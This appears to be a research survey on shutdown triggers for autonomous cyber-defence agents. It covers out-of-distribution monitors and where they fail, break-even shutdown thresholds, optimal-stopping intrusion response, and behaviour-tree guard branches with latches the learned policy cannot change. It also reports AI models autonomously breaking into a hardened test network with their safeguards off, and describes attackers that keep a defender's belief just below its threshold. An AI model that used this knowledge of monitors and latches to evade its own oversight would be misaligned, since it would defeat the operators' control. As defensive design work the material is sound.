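There is also evidence that unfamiliar transitions can be nearly harmless. The paper appears to give a score of −1.2 for the one B_line episode flagged at ρ = 0. Disruption of Op_Server carries a penalty of 10 points a turn, so the attacker was not disrupting it at the flagged step, whether the score covers that step or the whole episode.

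Moving the agent to a new setting can also set off the alarm. Koutsoukos reported an episode on an emulation testbed, which runs real software on virtual machines, with the same defender and attacker as in the simulator. After the agent analysed User2, the network entered a state that had never followed in the simulator's recordings. According to a project report from Vanderbilt University, the team used the monitor to study how the simulator and the testbed differ. The monitor is useful for that, but an alarm caused by such a difference would be a poor reason to shut down a factory.

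A situation can be familiar to the monitor and still be very harmful. If the monitor were built from recordings of the sleeping defender, B_line would be unopposed in the data. It would start disrupting Op_Server after about 15 turns and do so on every turn after that. A disrupted server staying disrupted would then be one of the most common transitions in the data, so the monitor would never flag it.

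The researchers recorded a competent defender, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a later experiment with the team's agent, B_line had root access somewhere in the network on 903 of 10,000 steps. The monitor had flagged only one B_line episode in a thousand, so it presumably classifies nearly all such steps as normal.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses image classifiers to argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. Brightening a set of photographs cut one classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also made mistakes on ordinary photographs, which an OOD monitor is supposed to accept. The equivalent test for a cyber-defence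 agent is whether the alarm comes on when the agent's responses are about to fail, which the Vanderbilt experiments did not measure.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model or for low confidence in its predictions, because a new kind of input may produce neither. This objection doesn't apply to the Vanderbilt monitor, which compares transitions directly with the recordings, but the objection from Guérin and colleagues does.

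An OOD alarm can have several causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes them using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the design of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within the design, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered well. The Vanderbilt monitor would raise the same alarm for a foreign sign and for one missing from the recordings, but no alarm for a familiar sign that the model gets wrong. According to the paper, an OOD alarm may also mean only that a sensor is faulty.

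The monitor can also miss slow changes, because it checks one step at a time and every step of a slow attack may look familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement-learning agents, lists slow shifts in the environment among the conditions that agents have to withstand, along with sensor malfunctions and more sudden disturbances.

The alarm is still useful. In *Trident* (2026), trained defenders did far worse against a new attacker than against the default one, so unfamiliarity is a fair reason to lower an agent's confidence in its defence. But unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to establish that the agent cannot mitigate the threat.

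### Inferring the attacker's actions

The time check depends on knowing what the attacker has done, but the defender never sees this directly. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, which the Vanderbilt team posted in June 2026, describes a way to infer it from two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them.

Training starts with two neural networks. The first compares the earlier and later observations and produces a short list of numbers that represents the attacker's hidden action. The second takes that list, the earlier observation and the defender's action, and predicts the later observation. It can only do this well if the numbers capture what the attacker did. A third network then learns to reproduce these numbers, and a fourth translates them into a named action, a target host and a subnet. The fourth network needs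 labelled examples, which the researchers got by modifying the simulator to reveal the attacker's moves.

They trained on 10,000 transitions per attacker and tested on 100 episodes of 100 steps. They also tested a mixed attacker, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and changes to B_line at a random moment.

| Attacker | Action correct, with the exact host | Action correct, with the subnet |
|---|---|---|
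| B_line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% |

This is a better basis for a trigger than the OOD monitor, because a time-based rule can use "the attacker has just gained root access on Ent2" but not "this transition is new". The accuracy for subnets is especially encouraging, since the decision to cut off the operational subnet depends mainly on whether the attacker has got into it.

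Errors add up over a whole attack, though, because an attacker needs five steps to get from discovering a host to disrupting it. If errors are independent, the method correctly identifies all five steps and their exact hosts about 79% of the time for B_line but only 28% for Meander. It also identifies the move the attacker has just made, so predicting the next one requires another model.

The results include very little data on attacks against Op_Server, where a shutdown decision would depend on them most. Over 100 B_line episodes, during the steps when the attacker had root access somewhere, only three of the inferred actions targeted Op_Server, and for Meander none did. The accuracy figures therefore come almost entirely from the other two subnets.

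The agent may also face an unknown attacker. It normally infers which attacker it faces and selects a learned model to match. If it has no matching model, an action called PolicyNotFound! records the transitions for people to study later. RedSwitch is new only in that it combines two known attackers. On a real network, nobody can modify the intruder to reveal the right answers, so training examples would have to come from staged attacks.

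The paper also proposes an intrusion score. A host scores 0 if it is clean, 1 if the attacker has user-level access and 10 if the attacker has root access, and the network's score is the sum. This score would be a bad trigger because root access on User3 counts as much as root access on Op_Server. Weighting each host by its importance would fix that.

### Putting the signs together

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes runtime contracts that adjust an agent's authority in a "non-compensatory" way, meaning that a good result on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. The same principle suits a shutdown trigger, so the five signs should not be averaged into a single danger score. For example, a valid signature on the agent's code should not offset the fact that the attacker is four steps from disrupting Op_Server. But letting any one sign shut down the network would expose it to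 false alarms from all five.

It would be better for each sign to justify a different measure. An OOD alarm by itself should bring in a person and perhaps restrict the agent's actions. If there are doubts about the agent's code, the agent should be halted and a simpler defence should take over. Isolating or stopping parts of the network should require evidence about the attack itself: responses have failed even though the tools worked, the attacker has returned when the neighbouring hosts were already clean, or there is too little time for any response to finish.

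Suppose the attacker has root access on Ent2 in the factory. If Restore works and there is time to use it, the agent should do so, however unfamiliar the situation looks. Now suppose Restore has failed twice on Ent2 but works on Ent1, and the attacker is an estimated four steps from disrupting Op_Server. The tool itself works, but it has not removed the attacker from Ent2, so the agent has good grounds to cut off the operational subnet. An OOD alarm should then make the agent act sooner, because the four-step estimate comes from a model of attackers that this one may not resemble.

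## Deciding when shutdown costs less than carrying on

Cutting off the operational subnet stops useful work whether or not the threat is real, and an agent can be wrong even when it has good grounds for the cut. The agent therefore needs a threshold for how likely an unmitigable threat must be before shutting down is expected to do less harm than carrying on.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the threat cannot be mitigated, L the loss if it continues, S the cost of the shutdown, and r the share of L that the shutdown fails to prevent.

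Carrying on costs pL on average, assuming that ordinary responses deal with every lesser threat at negligible cost. Shutting down costs S whether or not the threat was real, plus rL if it was, so the average is S + prL. Shutdown is cheaper when S + prL < pL, which rearranges to:

p > S / (L(1 − r))

Suppose the attacker is about to disrupt Op_Server with 50 turns left in the game. At 10 points a turn, L is 500. Assume that a shutdown takes the server out of service for ten turns and that each of those turns also costs 10 points, so S is 100. Assume too that 10% of the damage happens anyway. The threshold is then 100 / 450, or about 0.22. The values of S and r are invented, since the game has no shutdown, and the threshold moves a lot when they change:

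| Case | L | S | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Only 20 turns left | 200 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Only 10 turns left | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| Attacker mostly past the cut | 500 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Cheap measure, such as isolating one office machine | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Shutdown is never the better choice when the threshold is 1 or more. The results in the two rows with fewer turns left are partly an artefact of the game, which ends at turn 100, while a real factory would keep running. Outside the simulator, L should cover the time until people could evict the attacker some other way.

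The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when one outcome is ruinous. If an attack could injure someone, L is enormous and the threshold is close to zero. But S is enormous too if an abrupt stop could cause injury, and the formula cannot then replace the process engineers' list of safe states.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) uses a rule of the same form for isolating a company network automatically. The rule divides the cost of containment by the expected loss times the probability that the attack succeeds. With figures from the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment, the result is $15 million / (0.739 × $92.58 million), or 0.219. In the paper's simulation, the software isolated the network within seconds of the attacker starting to probe it.

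The closeness to 0.22 is a coincidence, and the inputs are questionable. The $92.58 million is an expected annual loss that already includes the 0.739 chance of success, so the formula counts that chance twice. By the paper's own ranges, one successful attack costs about $113.5 million, which would put the threshold at 0.18.

The $15 million estimate of S, the cost of a shutdown, matters more. It is the ransom Caesars reportedly paid, not the cost of isolating a network. MGM did isolate its own network by hand and lost over $100 million, but that sum includes the cost of the attack as well as the shutdown. If containment alone cost $84 million or more, the threshold would pass 1 and the software should never isolate the network. An organisation that wants to use the rule should spend most of its effort on estimating S.

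### What an alarm is worth

The comparison also depends on p, which people tend to overestimate after an alarm. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 involves an unmitigable threat, and that the alarm goes off in 99% of those episodes and 1.5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, although the Vanderbilt out-of-distribution monitor did flag 1.5% of ordinary Meander episodes.

In 100,000 episodes there are 100 unmitigable threats, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also goes off in about 1,499 of the other 99,900 episodes. An alarm is therefore genuine about 99 times in 1,598, so p is about 0.06. Shutting down in response to the alarm loses 103 points on average, compared with 31 for carrying on.

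If a second alarm has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it also goes off in 98 of the 99 real cases but in only about 22 of the 1,499 false ones. When both alarms go off, p is about 0.81, far above the threshold.

That jump depends on the two alarms making errors independently. Two alarms that read the same faulty sensor will go wrong together. If the second alarm repeats more than about 23% of the first's false alarms, p after both falls below the threshold, and if it repeats half of them, p is only 0.12.

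In the factory, most of the signs in the previous section come from the same 52-bit summary, so a designer shouldn't count "the attacker is back on Ent2" and "the attacker is four steps from disrupting Op_Server" as independent pieces of evidence. A signature check on a separate machine would be independent, but it would give evidence about the agent's code rather than the attacker's position.

### Why waiting can pay

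So far the agent has had two options, shutting down now or never. It can also look again first.

With p = 0.3 and the original losses, the agent loses 115 points on average if it shuts down now and 150 if it carries on. Suppose a one-turn check would settle whether the threat is unmitigable. If it is, the agent loses 10 points during the check, 100 for the shutdown and 49 for the damage the shutdown fails to prevent, or 159 in all. If it isn't, the agent loses nothing. The average loss is about 48 points, less than half the loss from shutting down at once, even though p is already above the threshold for shutting down.

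Suppose the attacker is about to wipe Op_Server and its backups, so a shutdown one turn later would save nothing. Checking first then leads to an average loss of 150, and the agent should shut down immediately. Waiting is also worthless if no available check could change the decision. An agent that keeps collecting alerts from the same unreliable sensor learns very little and still incurs the losses caused by delay.

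*Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) uses a simulated chemical plant to measure how often a check is worth the delay. In the main example, a group of sensor readings stops changing. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or an input module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The two faults look identical, and the wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards a protective shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault has occurred.

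The dataset holds 9,908 decisions of this general kind. For each one, Ruzbahani ran the simulator forward from the same moment under every available action and recorded the costs. Those runs held the true cause fixed, and gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% to 1.3% of decisions. This is expected because the right repair is nearly always among the available actions, and gathering evidence only delays it.

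But the defender doesn't know the cause, so Ruzbahani ran the link-or-module cases under both causes and weighted the results by how probable each cause was on the evidence. Gathering evidence was now best in 15.5% of these ambiguous decisions, and in 33.1% in a harder set of cases where the plant had no backup channel for the readings. On the harder set, training a decision rule on the weighted results instead narrowed the gap between its costs and those of the best available action by 11%.

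Anyone who reviews a shutdown trigger by replaying old incidents knows how each one ended, so every pause will look like a mistake. When a backup channel was available, the two kinds of training worked about equally well, presumably because switching to it is safe even before anyone knows the cause. A standby server would do the same job in the factory.

The incidents in the dataset are faults, not attacks. Ruzbahani warns that an adversary who forges or suppresses evidence would violate the method's assumptions. Such an adversary could also exploit an agent that always waits for one more check.

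### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to act while evidence is still arriving. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) applied it to a defender who can act only once, and proved that the best policy is to act when the probability of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, extended this to several steps in a fixed order. Their defender can first revoke all user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, and then block the internet addresses that the intrusion detector has flagged. The last step blocks all outside traffic at the gateway, which ends both the intrusion and the service. This is effectively an emergency shutdown, which makes this work the closest thing to a tested shutdown rule.

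The defender can't see the attacker. At each time step it counts severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts, and updates its belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 at each step, so the update has two parts:

q = b + 0.01 × (1 − b)

new b = q × f₁ / (q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₀)

Here f₁ is the probability of seeing those counts during an intrusion and f₀ is the probability of seeing them otherwise. Each step repeats the earlier base-rate calculation. If b is 0.05 and the counts are ten times as likely under an intrusion, b rises to 0.39, and a second step with equally suspicious counts raises it to 0.87.

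Hammar and Stadler proved that, if higher counts consistently point towards an intrusion, the best policy has one threshold for each defensive action, and the thresholds never fall along the sequence of actions. Blocking the gateway therefore needs at least as much certainty as revoking certificates. The defender earns 1 point for each time step of service, and blocking the gateway ends the episode. Blocking it before any intrusion loses about 100 points on average, because service would have continued for about that many time steps before the attack.

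The algorithm learned the thresholds by trial. It nudged them all at random, ran one episode with the nudge and one with its opposite, and moved towards whichever did better. The alert statistics were measured on an emulated network of 31 components over 21,000 time steps of 30 seconds. After 10,000 training episodes, the policies stopped almost every intrusion and seldom acted before one began. They clearly beat a policy that acted on any alert, and also Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, set to drop suspicious traffic by itself. They also beat a classic method with a single threshold of 0.75.

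The results were weaker against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts mostly overlapped with normal traffic. The defender was more likely to act against them before any intrusion had started. If that action is the last one, it is a false shutdown. Each evaluation used 500 simulated episodes but only five in the emulated network.

A bigger obstacle to using these thresholds for an emergency branch is that they apply to b, the probability that an intrusion is happening, while the branch depends on p, the probability that ordinary responses can't stop it. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each of three attackers and fixed in advance how many steps it takes to stop each one. Training for the expert attacker therefore assumes that blocking the gateway is necessary, and the policy doesn't have to estimate whether it is. The policy also can't reopen the gateway, so the model has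 no outage of limited length and no recovery cost.

Later work relaxed some of the other assumptions:

- *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) let the attacker adapt. The attacker's best reply has thresholds as well: it holds off while the defender's belief is high, and breaks off an intrusion when the belief climbs too far.
- *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) split the response to an attack on a larger network into many separate stopping problems, each with its own boundary between acting and waiting.
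- *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) retains the ordered thresholds. If acting is right with few steps left, it is also right at the same belief with more steps left.

The adaptive attacker is the most worrying of these for a shutdown trigger. An intruder who can estimate the defender's belief has a reason to keep it just below the shutdown threshold, so it would be a mistake to publish the exact threshold or to rely on alert counts alone.

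### A price that the simulator doesn't set

CAGE Challenge 2 provides no value for S, the cost of a shutdown. It deducts a point for each use of Restore but has no shutdown action, so a policy can't learn from it when a shutdown is worthwhile.

If a shutdown action were added, the size of its penalty would largely determine what the agent learned. The best agent from Wolk and colleagues loses an average of 11.5 points over 100 turns against B_line. If shutdown carried a single 5-point penalty and prevented all later ones, an agent could beat that score by switching off the factory on the first turn of every game. If the penalty were 20 points, the agent would do better to keep defending. If lost production instead incurred a 10-point penalty every turn until the end of the game, the same as the attacker's disruption, stopping Op_Server would never reduce the total loss.

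Another problem is that good defenders already cope with the training attackers, B_line and Meander, so training against them would include almost no episodes in which shutdown was the right choice. Even if 1 episode in 1,000 were unmitigable, 10,000 training episodes would contain only about ten examples. Potteiger and colleagues note that agents in this field already learn from sparse penalties instead of regular rewards for progress.

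The choice can be sensitive to the penalty for using Restore. If the penalty rose from 1 point to 10, restoring a server would take ten turns to make up for it, and restoring a user machine would take a hundred, the length of the longest game. Leaving aside the risk that the attacker spreads, a well-trained agent would then stop restoring user machines. These are calculations from the scoring rule, not experimental results.

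Experiments on reward design have so far addressed related questions. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) changed the rewards of the attacker in CAGE Challenge 2 and gave it two new abilities, flooding a machine with traffic and a quieter kind of exploit. Attackers rewarded for each stage of progress were more successful than those trained on the original scoring. Retraining the defender against these attackers significantly improved its score, but its strongest action was still Restore.

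The same paper cites Bates and colleagues (2023) for evidence that the size and sign of rewards in CAGE Challenge 2 affect how much training an agent needs. Neither experiment varies the penalty for a disruptive action and counts how often the defender uses it, which a designer would want to know. Until someone runs that experiment, it seems safer to keep the shutdown decision out of the learned policy. People who know the plant can set S, and an explicit rule can apply it.

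### Stronger attackers

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is the input most likely to go out of date. If it rose a little more than fourfold, to about 1 unmitigable episode in 230, a single alarm would reach the 0.22 threshold with the error rates above. The earlier conclusion that one alarm isn't enough would then no longer hold.

Attackers are improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

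The models did original research, forming hypotheses about the hardened services and building their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Automated protection ran on the network's machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A router configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

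So the test shows that good preventive controls can fail, which should raise estimates of how often intruders get in. It provides little evidence about how often an intrusion can't be mitigated, because nobody tried to mitigate one. It also doesn't show that attacks are now too fast to respond to, since 15 hours is plenty of time to reinstall a server. An attacker could presumably reuse the research from one break-in to make the next much faster, but the test didn't measure that.

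Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. Openly downloadable models are four to six months behind, so comparable abilities will probably be widely available during 2027.

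The number of attacks is also rising. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, or over six times the earlier monthly average, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If unmitigable threats had also risen sixfold, one alarm would give a p of about 0.28, which would justify a shutdown. But reports can also rise because victims have started to look for AI. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and more cheaply, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. More attacks of a familiar kind may mean more work for Restore but hardly any more shutdowns.

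Stronger attackers are also harder to detect. In Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos's extended game, the defender's routine monitoring detects an ordinary exploit 95% of the time and the quiet one 10% of the time. If the shutdown alarm's detection rate fell from 99% to 10% while its false alarm rate stayed at 1.5%, two independent alarms at the old base rate would give a p of only 0.04. The alarm would also miss nine in ten unmitigable threats, so its silence would not be reassuring. A designer who raises the base rate to allow for better attackers should therefore also lower the detection rate, and the two changes move p in opposite directions.

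Because p is so uncertain, an organisation may do better to reduce S. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's advice includes being able to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running. If a standby server or a rehearsed switch to manual control cut the factory's S from 100 to 25, the threshold would fall from 0.22 to about 0.06, and the agent would be justified in acting on a single alarm.

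## Writing the emergency branch into the behaviour tree

An explicit shutdown rule is useful only if the behaviour tree reaches it in time, which depends on where the rule sits in the tree. A later version of the Vanderbilt team's trees for CAGE Challenge 2 has the closest thing to an emergency branch in a published defence agent.

### The Vanderbilt tree

The tree that Potteiger and colleagues published in October 2024 has a sequence node at its root. The names of its conditions end in a question mark, and those of its actions end in an exclamation mark. The root's first child is a fallback node that deals with strategy. If its condition NotSelectStrategy? fails, the tick reaches SelectStrategy!, which picks a strategy to match the attacker. The root's second child, GetMetaAction!, chooses the kind of move to make on this tick, and the rest of the tree carries out the choice:

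- GetAnalysisAction! uses Monitor or Analyze.
- GetDetectorAction! deploys a decoy.
- GetMitigateAction! uses Remove or Restore.

Trained neural networks make these choices. GetMetaAction! has one policy for the B_line attacker and another for Meander, and a separate network uses the last five observations to identify which attacker is present.

The nodes exchange data with the simulator only through a blackboard, a shared store of named values. The simulator writes the latest observation there, the tree adds its chosen action, and the simulator then carries out that action. Each node can access only the values it needs.

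The team tested the tree against RedSwitch, which in this test changed from Meander to B_line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. CardiffUni's winning agent identifies the attacker during the first three steps and doesn't check again. It scored −32.03 on average over 1,000 episodes, while the tree scored −19.56. A version of the tree that received a signal from the simulator when the switch happened scored −17.84, so the ordinary tree achieved about 88% of that version's improvement over CardiffUni's agent. Against attackers that don't switch, the ordinary tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni's agent. The improvement therefore comes from checking again during the attack, which an emergency branch also has to do.

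The team evolved this tree in a simplified game in which a firefighter tries to contain a fire spreading through a network. The scoring gave points for the parts of the network the firefighter could see, and deducted points for burnt locations and for every node in the tree. An emergency branch would probably not survive this process, because it would lose points in every game and help only in rare ones. A person should write the branch and add it after evolution has finished.

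### A safe action that restores one host

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* adds two conditions, ID? and OOD?, and an action, GetSafeAction!, to the behaviour tree. The conditions use the team's out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. If the latest transition is familiar, the rest of the tree runs as before. Otherwise, GetSafeAction! runs Restore on the affected host.

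GetSafeAction! therefore restores a host and does not shut anything down. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* still mapped it to Restore in June 2026. GetMitigateAction! could already use Restore, so GetSafeAction! only gives the agent another occasion to restore a host.

The researchers tested the tree with and without GetSafeAction! over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with the attacker switching from Meander to B_line. With GetSafeAction!, the tree restored the affected host one step before changing to the B_line policy. Transitions then returned to those covered by the monitor's training data, and each episode had between 0 and 2 out-of-distribution (OOD) transitions. Without GetSafeAction!, the tree still changed policy, but the network kept moving into states outside that training data.

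A likely reason is that Meander leaves behind compromised hosts that B_line would not have taken. The recordings of B_line don't contain this combination of compromised hosts, and Restore removes it. The experiment is good evidence that a policy should take over from a familiar state. It is weaker evidence of safety because it counts unfamiliar transitions rather than compromised hosts or lost points.

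GetSafeAction! also has no latch, so the tree returns to normal as soon as a transition looks familiar. That suits a change of policy, but not an attack that keeps coming back or one for which the agent has no policy. The paper's stated aim is for the agent to refer situations it can't handle to human experts, but the tree has no action for contacting one.

### Last resort or first check

The emergency action may never run if it is the last child of a fallback node, after all the ordinary responses. If a Restore command hangs, it returns Running on every tick, so the fallback node never reaches the emergency action.

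A response that wrongly returns Success also blocks the emergency branch. This could easily happen with Remove if the action returns Success once it has sent the command, without using Analyze to check the result. The fallback node then stops at that response while the attacker carries on.

The alternative is a guard, a check that comes first in the root sequence. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) defines a node's influence region as the set of situations in which changing that node could change what the tree does. This region includes every situation for the first child of the root, but only those in which every earlier child has returned Failure for the last child of a fallback node.

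Timeouts partly fix the last-child design, because a response that hangs eventually returns Failure. But three responses with ten-minute timeouts could delay the emergency action by half an hour, and timeouts don't help when a response wrongly returns Success.

The guard has many more chances to be wrong. If the tree ticks every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, a trigger that misfires once in 10,000 ticks would cause a false shutdown about every three and a half days.

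The guard's conditions therefore need to be strict, but they can still let the tree try ordinary responses first. Each response writes its verified result to the blackboard, and the guard reads that record. The tree can then check a condition such as "Restore has failed twice on Ent2 but works on Ent1" on every tick, even while another action is hanging.

The tree's modularity also makes a guard easy to add, because the designer only has to insert one new child at the front. In a finite state machine, an older design that lists an agent's states and the routes between them, the designer may have to add a route to the emergency state from every other state.

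### A worked branch

The branch below is an untested illustration. It cuts the factory's operational subnet off from the enterprise subnet and assumes the operational subnet can run alone for some hours. It also assumes the software can send several commands in one tick, which CAGE Challenge 2 does not allow.

```
Sequence: root
    Fallback: guard
        Sequence: all clear
            Condition: the latch is not set
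            Condition: no trigger is active
        Sequence: emergency branch
            Carry on: set the latch
            Carry on: withdraw the learned policy's credentials
            Carry on: Fallback: safe state
                Condition: test messages cannot cross the link
                Timeout (2 ticks): close the link at the firewall
                Timeout (2 ticks): turn off the port at the switch
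            Carry on: send or update the operator's alert
            Action: run the scripted defence (always Running)
    Ordinary defence: the existing tree
```

"Carry on" and "Timeout" are decorators. Colledanchise and Ögren define a decorator as a node with a single child that can change the child's status or withhold ticks from it. "Carry on" returns Success to its parent whatever its child returns. Without it, one failure would stop the sequence, so a broken firewall would prevent the operator from getting an alert.

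The emergency branch withdraws the learned policy's credentials before it takes any action on the network. Stopping the ticks prevents new decisions, but queued commands could still run, and an attacker who had taken over the policy could keep using its account. The branch needs its own account, limited to the actions listed in the branch.

The last action keeps the rest of the network defended by running a simple script that uses Monitor, Analyze and Restore on the enterprise servers. If the action did nothing, the attacker would face no opposition in the enterprise subnet, much as it does against the sleeping defender. The action always returns Running, so the root sequence never moves on to the ordinary defence.

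Returning Failure would also keep the ordinary defence from running, but the root would then return Failure too. Ögren and Sprague let the user decide what happens next, such as switching the robot off, so an emergency could halt the agent by accident.

The latch needs more protection than the other values on the blackboard. The learned policy should not have permission to change it, and the software should store it on disk. If the latch existed only in memory, an attacker could end the emergency by crashing the agent and letting it restart. A crash also stops the ticks, so no branch runs. A separate machine should therefore alert an operator whenever the ticks stop.

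### Five ticks

Suppose the attacker has root access on Ent2 and is four steps from disrupting Op_Server. The agent has used Restore on Ent2 twice. The first attempt failed, and the agent has not yet checked the second. Restore works on Ent1, so the tool is not at fault. The trigger becomes active when the blackboard shows two failures on Ent2, a working tool and an attacker within four steps of disrupting Op_Server.

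1. The latch is not set and the blackboard shows only one failure, so the guard succeeds and the tick reaches the ordinary defence. The defence checks Ent2, finds the attacker still there and records the second failure. It then starts a third Restore, which returns Running.
2. The guard reads the second failure, and the tick goes to the emergency branch. The branch sets the latch and withdraws the policy's credentials. Test messages still cross the link, so it tells the firewall to close it, and that command returns Running. The operator gets an alert saying that the link is still open, and the scripted defence starts. The third Restore no longer receives ticks, so the tree interrupts it.
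3. Ent2 has stopped reporting because of the interrupted Restore, and the trigger is no longer active. The latch keeps the branch running anyway. The firewall rejects the command because the account's password has expired, so the command returns Failure. On the same tick, the fallback node tries the switch instead, and that command returns Running. The alert now mentions the firewall.
4. Test messages no longer cross the link. The safe-state condition succeeds, neither command receives a tick, and the alert says that the subnet is cut off.
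5. A routine update has put back the switch's old settings, and test messages cross again. The branch tries the firewall first, which costs it a tick before it can go back to the switch.

The emergency branch then keeps returning Running until an operator releases the latch. The release must also clear the count of failed restores, or the guard could read the old count on the next tick and set the latch again.

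The delay at tick 5 occurs because the tree has no memory of the firewall rejecting the command earlier. A condition that reads earlier failures from the blackboard would let the tree go straight to the switch.

### Memory, interruptions and repeated commands

A control node with memory remembers which of its children have finished and doesn't run them again until the whole node is done. If the safe-state node had used memory during the emergency, it could have treated the cut at tick 4 as finished and missed the open link at tick 5. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend memory only where no unexpected event can undo a finished step, as with an industrial robot arm that picks up and places objects in a fixed workspace. An intruder undoes finished steps on purpose, so the root, the guard and the safe-state node should have no memory.

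The names of the nodes can mislead a designer. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) describes two kinds of sequence node. If a child is still running at the next tick, a ReactiveSequence starts again from the first child, while a plain Sequence returns to the running child. With a plain Sequence at the root, the guard would look correct in a diagram but would not run during an hour-long Restore. Ingrand's software translates trees into a formal language so that a program can check properties like this one before anyone uses the tree.

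The tree interrupts a running action when ticks stop reaching it, so the designer has to decide for each action whether an interruption should stop it at once, undo it or let it finish in the background. Restore takes one turn in the simulator, but interrupting it on a real server could leave the machine unable to start. Ingrand lists how a tree halts an action, including whether it waits for the action to stop, among the issues that implementers face. The guard must not wait, or a slow Restore would delay the emergency branch just as it does in the last-child design.

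Because the branch starts again on every tick, each of its commands has to be safe to repeat. The branch should set authority to level 1 rather than lower it by one level, which would reduce it further on each tick. It should turn the port off rather than toggle it, because toggling would reconnect the subnet on every second tick. An alert should update one incident instead of sending a new message every 30 seconds. Restarting a server is never safe to repeat, because a server that gets a restart command on every tick would not finish starting.

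A timeout makes the tree stop waiting for a command to finish, but it may not cancel the command. A slow firewall could close the link an hour later, after the operator has ended the emergency. Each command should therefore carry the incident number and an expiry time, and the equipment or the software controlling it should reject expired commands.

Colledanchise and Ögren also describe a decorator that lets its child fail a set number of times and then returns Failure without trying it again. This is useful for Restore in the ordinary defence. It would be a bad choice for the commands that cut the link, because an attacker who made them fail that many times could then reopen the link permanently.

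### A guarantee for learned controllers

The guard in the worked branch resembles a design with a mathematical proof behind it. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, wanted to use a learned controller that performs well but might do something dangerous or never finish. They put two guards in front of it:

```
Sequence
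    Fallback
        Condition: safety is OK
        Emergency controller
    Fallback
        Condition: time remains
        Reliable hand-written controller
    Learned controller
```

In Sprague and Ögren's design, the learned controller runs only while the system is safe and the time limit has not passed. If it takes too long, the hand-written controller finishes the task. A cyber-defence agent could use the same three layers, with a scripted defence as the middle layer in place of the hand-written controller. However, the hand-written controller has a proof that it reaches its goal, and no defence script has one.

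The design was tested on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright by moving back and forth. The neural network alone took 10.3 seconds, the hand-written controller 20.2, and the combined tree 14.8. The combined tree used about 20% more control effort than the network alone and about half as much as the hand-written controller.

The safety guarantee depends on a lemma about how far the system can move in one tick. Let O be the states to avoid and S the states in which the guard lets the rest of the tree run. Let d be a distance the system can never cover in one tick while the rest of the tree is running. Starting from any reachable state outside S but within d of it, the emergency controller must avoid O and return the system to S within a bounded time. If it can, the whole tree avoids O, whatever the learned controller does.

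The proof considers one tick at a time. While the system is in S, it is not in O. When the learned controller takes it out of S, it has moved less than d, so it is still in the zone that the emergency controller can handle. The guard detects the exit on the next tick, and the emergency controller returns the system to S.

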